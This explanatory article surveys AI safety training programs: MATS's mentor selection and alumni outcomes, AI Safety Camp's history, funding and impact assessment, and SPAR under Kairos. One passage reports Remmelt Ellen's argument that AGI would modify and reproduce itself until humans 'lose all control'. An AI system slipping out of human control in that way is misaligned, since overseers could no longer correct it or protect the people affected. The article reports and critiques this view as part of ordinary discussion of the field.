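MATS accepted the top tenth of mentor applicants outright and rejected the bottom 40%. In the middle group, it chose returning mentors based on ratings from earlier fellows and staff. For new mentors, staff listed research areas they thought deserved a boost, filled some places with applicants from those areas, and chose the rest on merit. MATS rejected about 80% of applicants overall, so staff used their judgment to choose roughly half of those accepted.

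Haimes has good reason to worry that MATS picks mentors to suit its funder. Kidd told him that from the beginning he had tried to work out how Coefficient Giving made its funding decisions and to reproduce the process at MATS. He built the committee from the experts the funder consulted or would have consulted. The funder liked the system and gave MATS more money.

Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has long left the choice of mentors to MATS. That addresses interference but not shared taste, because a funder has little reason to interfere with a committee made up of its own preferred advisers. Staff discretion over the middle group is a better defense. Kidd said MATS has often used that discretion to support unfashionable research, and that twenty long shots can add up to a large part of the program.

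### From theory to testing real models

The choice of mentors shows how much the subject has changed. In summer 2022 they included John Wentworth and Stuart Armstrong, who worked mainly on theory, and Beth Barnes, who tested models for dangerous abilities. That winter the program added Nanda, who worked on interpretability, and more theorists, such as Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares.

By the time of *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the people MATS advertised were mostly researchers who experiment on existing models, many of them at AI companies. They included Sam Bowman and Ethan Perez of Anthropic; the security researcher Nicholas Carlini; Shlegeris, who works on AI control; and Hobbhahn, a former fellow who co-founded Apollo Research.

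Kidd thinks this follows the wider field. He told Cognitive Revolution that most of the field's money and people now go into a plan to build AI that speeds up safety research more than everything else. He compared MATS to an index fund, which invests across the whole market instead of trying to pick winners. With that approach, MATS will tend to change direction when the field does, except in its long shots.

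### What MATS alumni do

MATS counted 527 alumni in spring 2026. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. More than 200 alumni work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the research institute RAND and similar organizations. Alumni founded Apollo Research and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how models develop during training.

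MATS gives no response rate for the 80% figure. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it also applied the figure to alumni in general, not just those who finished before 2025. Its most recent survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of the 446 people who had been through the program by the end of that year. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the answers, warns that alumni chose whether to respond and those who did were mostly the engaged and successful ones. The survey therefore cannot confirm a figure as high as 80%.

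*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports more cautious estimates from mentors, who judged that 41% of the scholars they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, and that 16% could found a new organization. Mentors have an interest in thinking well of their scholars, but they had also watched them work for months. Scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 9.2 out of 10 on average.

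Even an accurate count of jobs would not show how much difference MATS made, and the way it chooses people makes that harder to measure. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the people who can become research leaders fastest, rather than those the program would change most. Many of the people it picks would have done well anyway. Kidd acknowledged that it is still hard to see what would have happened without MATS.

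In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kidd argued that MATS should be compared with a junior researcher getting a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping to find a mentor there. He said that many rejected applicants were proficient researchers or engineers, some with AI safety experience, who had no better option. If so, the program matters even to strong applicants. MATS could test this by following up with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

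### Criticism of MATS

The most serious criticism of MATS is that it trains people who then help AI companies build more powerful models. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists three alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a startup incubator and described the work there as boosting safety. The analysis originally listed five alumni, but MATS removed two because they had not completed the program in the period under study.

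Three is a small number, but it depends on who answered and how they described their own jobs. It also leaves out harder cases, such as a safety researcher at an AI company who never works on capabilities but may make its models more reliable, and therefore easier to sell.

Kidd told Haimes that he does not treat AI companies' market value as evidence that they are helping the world. To judge which employers matter, MATS relies partly on the committee that selects its mentors. This is a reasonable use of expert opinion, but it means the committee helps decide both what MATS teaches and what counts as success.

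An older criticism came from a memo circulated in the field's early growth years, which opposed turning AI safety into a mass movement. It warned that weak researchers would spread bad ideas. Kidd disagrees with parts of that argument, but he also took from the memo a concern that the first programs would have an outsized effect on which research directions took hold. That concern helped persuade him to set up the mentor committee.

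In *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, MATS pointed to its selection of applicants, its curriculum and the support staff it introduced in winter 2022–23. These staff help fellows but do not evaluate them, so fellows can raise problems that they would hide from a mentor.

Other critics argue that if employers use MATS as a hiring pipeline, they will push it to produce dependable staff rather than people able to lead organizations. Kidd partly shares the concern. He thinks the field is short of "amplifiers", people who manage researchers and understand the technical work without doing it themselves, and he said that relatively few MATS alumni have taken such jobs. In autumn 2026, MATS added a founding and field-building track aimed at some of these amplifiers.

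Haimes, who lives in Colorado, also criticized programs for persuading many people that AI safety is urgent, then offering the best support to the few who can move to Berkeley or London. Kidd replied that MATS has always accepted some remote fellows and pays for them to visit. It also gives other programs the names of good mentors it has no room for, at least a hundred of them. But he advised anyone in the United States who wants a technical safety job to move to the Bay Area, because much of what researchers know never gets published.

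### Other full-time fellowships

Kidd recommends several similar programs to people who can spend about three months in one of the hubs. They include Pivotal and LASR Labs in London, and the Astra fellowship at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Kidd advises Pivotal, so MATS has personal ties to some of its competitors as well as to BlueDot and LISA. ERA runs AI fellowships in Cambridge. Anthropic, an AI company, has its own fellows program and can hire the researchers it trains.

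Other fellowships focus on policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) train researchers, while Horizon places people with technical knowledge in US government and policy organizations. Aird co-founded IAPS and is a GovAI affiliate, and one of MATS's research managers was a GovAI fellow. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Aird once worked, runs a fellowship on preventing severe suffering in the far future. The Center for AI Safety has run a fellowship for philosophers.

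## Part-time research projects: AI Safety Camp and SPAR

AI Safety Camp and SPAR are for people who cannot spend ten weeks in Berkeley or London, often because they have a job or are finishing a degree.

### How the camp began

Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had been studying AI safety online for about a year, went to an effective altruism conference in London in November 2017. She later recounted that she wanted people to do research with and came up with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite potential collaborators. Tom McGrath, a doctoral student in mathematics, overheard her explaining the plan. Linsefors met Remmelt Ellen, the operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, while couchsurfing. Nandi Schoots, a data scientist, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson, found the Facebook group that Linsefors and Ellen had set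 up. The five formed a team within a week. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Ellen called himself "at best a co-founder" and credited Linsefors with starting the camp.

In their proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp, as it was first called, the organizers planned a two-week gathering for July 2018 and a small trial in April on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria. But 32 people applied for the trial, too many for the 12-person apartment they had reserved, so the organizers booked a whole hostel and made the trial the main event. They accepted 25 people, of whom 21 could come.

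Participants chose their own topics and formed five teams, which prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per person. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, each gave around €3,000. The largest gift, €4,000, came from Lotta and Claes Linsefors, presumably relatives.

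The organizers hoped that at least three participants would find research funding or a research job within a year. They reported reaching that goal in less than a month, helped by a grant from the researcher Paul Christiano to one team. Only two participants said they had changed their career plans, but many others had already decided to work on AI safety. Most organizers had no energy left for a second camp, so some participants organized one in Prague that October.

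### From a hostel to online teams

The fourth camp moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the program now runs entirely online. Ellen considers the third and fourth camps the weakest. He was burned out when he helped run the third, which took place in a Spanish hotel.

The first teams came up with their own projects and emailed senior researchers for advice, often getting slow replies. In 2022, established researchers proposed the projects and mentored the teams. Since 2023, anyone has been able to apply to lead a project.

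AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (2024) gives the yearly timetable. People who want to lead a project apply in September, and the organizers spend October helping them improve their plans. In November the camp publishes the accepted plans and opens applications for team members. Project leads interview applicants and choose their teams in December, and the teams work from mid-January to mid-April.

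A lead must spend at least ten hours a week on the project and do part of the research. Linsefors argued that this largely makes up for the leads' inexperience, and that planning and leading one project is much easier than mentoring people in general. MATS is limited by its need for well-known researchers, which the camp doesn't share. The camp is limited by the time its organizers need to comment on every proposal. It grew from 14 projects in 2023 to 26 in 2024, when two organizers handled 159 participants.

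### The funding crisis of 2024

By July 2022 the camp had received $600,000 from its three main institutional funders, according to the EA Forum page *AI Safety Camp*. Nearly half came from the Future Fund, the foundation attached to FTX, which collapsed that November.

Linsefors and Ellen had no money for their own salaries when they organized the ninth edition. Early in 2024 they announced that they had used up their savings and would not run a tenth without funding. A basic edition would cost $58,000, almost all of it to pay the two of them for four months. At the size of the ninth camp, that comes to less than $400 per participant.

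Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, said he had recommended against a grant because he found only a small fraction of the projects and leads planned for 2023 exciting, and the leads seemed markedly weaker than in earlier years. He had considered funding only the teams he liked, and he still thought the fund's earlier grants to the camp were good.

Another critic pointed out that only two of the eight papers the camp listed as its output were from 2022 or later, and argued that the strongest applicants now went to MATS. Linsefors replied that MATS could never take everyone worth training, and that some of her participants got into MATS afterwards. She thought most of the benefit came from what people learned, so critics should look at what participants published later. She gave the example of Hobbhahn, whom MATS also counts among its alumni.

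Habryka was judging the research, while Linsefors was defending the training. She accepted almost any project with a reasonable plan and a coherent explanation of how it might reduce the danger, because she thought nobody yet knew which approach would work. Each participant costs less than $400, so a funder can tolerate many weak projects. The participants give up more, since ten hours a week for three months is about 130 hours each. One told Linsefors they regretted joining because they could have learned more by spending the time on something else.

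### What the outside assessment measured

Linsefors and Ellen had already paid Arb Research, a small research firm, $10,000 to find out what the camp achieved. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tried to count the people who became AI safety researchers because of the camp. They looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI before the camp and had published something since, not counting work from their camp project. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

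They also surveyed participants from every camp. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of the total, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share is just 1.6%. Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, and worked out the cost as follows:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share who become researchers)

For 100 participants and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, the estimate ranges from $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 to $30,000 as the middle of the range. The Long-Term Future Fund was paying about $53,000 to support one person for a year of learning.

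A reader asked how this compared with other programs, so Holton converted the result into years of research. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and worked for ten years, a million dollars would produce 333 years of research. Joel Becker objected that the model Holton was borrowing discounts future work by 20% a year and gives research engineers a tenth of the weight of scientists. Holton then discounted the ten years to four and a half, assumed that only half of the recruits would become scientists, and got about 75 years. A three-year delay before people start work would halve that. The camp may still be good value, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has checked.

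The evaluators also had ties to the camp. Both of Arb's directors had attended it, and the camp lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations there. Ellen pointed out that Sam Holton, who led the evaluation, had no such connection, but also advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt".

The assessment does not refute Habryka's objection, because all three camps it covered took place before leads with little experience began running the projects. Those camps also had about 34 participants each, and there is no evidence that the same share of participants would become researchers in a camp of 159. Jan Kulveit similarly argued in reply to the report that the camps had differed too much in format and leadership to be evaluated as one program.

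Kidd thought the report had missed a benefit. Several MATS alumni had told MATS that leading projects at the camp or at SPAR helped them learn to direct research. He believes the field's main constraint is a shortage of people who can direct research.

### Ellen's case for stopping AI

Ellen thinks nobody will ever be able to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. In his account, companies would build machinery that replaces human workers and then modifies and reproduces itself. From then on "we lose all control", and mass destruction follows whether one such system comes to dominate or many interact. He therefore wants people outside the industry to work together to keep companies from building AGI.

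He also argues to people who expect researchers to solve the problem eventually that slowing AI down would give those researchers more time. Linsefors accepts this argument, though she thinks safe AI is probably possible and wants technical research to continue. Ellen is wary of much of that research. He worries about "safety-washing", in which a company uses safety work to make a dangerous system look acceptable.

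Ellen's case depends most on the claim that control is impossible, which is also its least supported claim. Ellen had shared writing by the engineer Forrest Landry that several researchers dismissed as the work of a crank. Ellen replied that they should examine the reasoning, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given Landry $170,000 and that the researcher Anders Sandberg had discussed the argument with Landry for six hours. Neither fact shows that the argument is sound. Ellen admitted that some of the pieces had been too unpolished to share. He leads a project with Sandberg to produce a formal version of the argument that other researchers could check. The project's grants total $305,000, including the $170,000 given to Landry.

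Ellen's views determine only part of the camp's work. In 2024 he and Linsefors each chose the projects for their own area, and most of the projects were in hers. About five projects in each of the 2024 and 2025 editions aimed to stop or pause AI, and the camp later reported that the number was doubling to ten.

The effect on funding is harder to isolate. Habryka had told the organizers that he had little interest in Ellen's area, but most of the other projects did not interest him either. Austin Chen made a small donation for the 2026 edition but hesitated to give more, partly because the campaign to stop AI seemed polarizing. Chen also thought that building AI sooner might even be good. When someone suggested letting donors pay only for the kinds of project they liked, Ellen was reluctant, saying that this could set the camp's organizers and teams against each other.

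Ellen's work also attracts some funders. AI Safety Camp appeals to donors who doubt that researchers can make AI safe in time, and its 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund came through the freedom track. The organizers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance. Ellen told Chen that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and gave this as a reason not to donate.

### The camp since the crisis

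The 2024 appeal raised $65,500 through the crowdfunding site Manifund, enough for a tenth edition in early 2025. That edition had 32 projects and received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before. Linsefors then stopped organizing the camp. She said nothing was wrong with it, but she was tired of running the same event and wanted to do other things. She stayed on as an adviser and has gone back to research.

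Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, took over the technical projects, and Ellen kept the ones on stopping or pausing AI. They planned the 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026 with 27 projects. AI Safety Camp (2025), the call for team members, lists one project to rank the goals of language models by how strongly the models favor them, another to make the simple classifiers that monitor a model harder to fool, and a third to map possible routes to an international treaty pausing AI. The protest group Stop AI was looking for local organizers, and Ellen led a writers' circle for critics of AI companies.

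In January 2026, Ellen asked donors for at least $20,000, and ideally $90,000, to run the camp again (*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*).

AI Safety Camp says it knows of 43 jobs in AI safety that alumni took and ten organizations that they founded. One alumnus co-founded BlueDot. This was probably Jamie Bernardi, since a team at the 2021 camp worked on "pessimistic agents", which he was researching at the time. AI Safety Support, which handled some of MATS's early grants, also came out of the camp.

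Projects that began there later raised about $1.4 million. Roughly two-thirds went to two projects, one on uncontrollable AI and one proposing policies for high-risk AI systems. Linsefors's willingness to try everything makes more sense if a few projects produce most of the results, but money raised is a poor measure of the work's quality.

### SPAR's student founders

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, started SPAR in spring 2023. It took the name and many of the materials from a program at Stanford, with help from Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher. According to SPAR (2023), BASIS wanted something for students who had finished an introductory reading course and had no obvious next step. It also thought graduate students and MATS participants could supervise undergraduates, even though MATS would not yet have accepted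 them as mentors.

One organizer had expected three to five projects, but twelve researchers each offered one, including people from Anthropic and Redwood Research. Mentors accepted 38 of the 96 applicants, 17 of them Berkeley students. Participants who knew little about AI safety had to take a student-run class alongside their project. The Berkeley students could earn course credit through the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the group's faculty adviser.

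BASIS began planning only about a month before the semester and did not apply for funding because it had heard that similar student programs had failed to get any. As a result, it could not promptly repay participants for computing costs. One person did most of the work, and the organizers had little idea which projects were going wrong.

Student groups at Georgia Tech and Stanford joined BASIS to run the next round that autumn. Gaurav Sett, who wrote the announcement, reported 18 projects in the first of two waves. SPAR was on its fifth round when it moved to Kairos in 2024.

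### SPAR under Kairos

Agustín Covarrubias and a colleague who posts under the name Topaz founded Kairos. They announced in *Introducing Kairos* (2024) that the organization would run SPAR and a mentoring program for organizers of university AI safety groups. Topaz was still co-director in spring 2026, presumably with Covarrubias.

A SPAR project lasts three months and takes 5 to 20 hours a week. Mentors choose their own participants, as they did at Berkeley. SPAR offered more than 130 projects for the round from February 16 to May 16, 2026, up from about 80 the previous autumn. This was the first round to include biosecurity, and its mentors came from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND and many universities.

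Applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 for the following round. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one applicant in twelve, whereas BASIS had taken two in five. Many of the extra applications were weak, but Kairos says the number of strong ones also grew. SPAR may therefore be losing its role as the program for people MATS rejects. Tristan Williams, who led a project at AI Safety Camp, thought SPAR would probably have considered him too inexperienced to lead one there, while the camp mainly judged his idea.

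Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and could give SPAR little attention. Its job advertisement that year, *Head of SPAR*, offered $170,000 to $230,000 for someone to take over the whole program. The new head would consider paying stipends, adding a third round each year and hiring research managers like those at MATS. Kairos has since filled the post, but announced the hire without naming the person. By then it had 12 staff and planned to have 18 by the end of the year.

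### Kairos's results and the shortage of generalists

Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after one of its programs. An AI agent searched for everyone in Kairos's records, and staff checked each match and decided whether the employer was working on safety. The method probably misses people with little information about themselves online, so the true number may be higher.

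The figure covers all of Kairos's programs, so it does not show how many of the 80 came through SPAR. Kairos had trained more than 1,000 people by 2026, which suggests a rate of about 8%, but many of them had finished too recently to have found a job. Kairos argues that it deserves much of the credit because many of the 80 had used no other safety program, and because it surveys participants before and after, though it has not published those surveys. People who join SPAR are already interested in the field, and Kairos has no comparison with similar applicants who did not get in.

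Kairos also says that its most promising participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR's case, now start making a difference within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Those are serious risks for a young person, particularly if they don't get the job they want.

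In April 2026 Covarrubias, Topaz and two colleagues argued that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, the people who start and run projects and put money to use. They said training for researchers had improved enormously, but almost nobody was finding and preparing people for generalist work. Kairos had already started the Generator Residency with Constellation to give generalists time and advice to build something.

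The shortage of grantmakers and Kidd's complaint about the lack of "amplifiers" both support this view. But these opinions are not fully independent, because Coefficient Giving pays for both MATS and Kairos, and Kairos says the funder substantially shaped its new strategy. The projects that generalists start will be a better test. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two that came out of the residency by November: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

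### University groups and smaller programs

The mentoring program for university organizers is now called the Pathfinder Fellowship. It funds student groups and pairs their leaders with more experienced ones, and it has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos plans to pay regional organizers who each look after several groups, and to start new groups at leading universities. It has also taken over the Global Challenges Project, a series of short workshops for students considering a career in AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos now thinks such workshops are the best way to get people who already know about the field to start working in it full-time.

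Several smaller organizations offer other ways to try AI safety research. Apart Research, which Esben Kran founded, holds weekend hackathons and helps some teams develop their results into papers. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supports students around Harvard and MIT, and Future Impact Group runs part-time research projects online.
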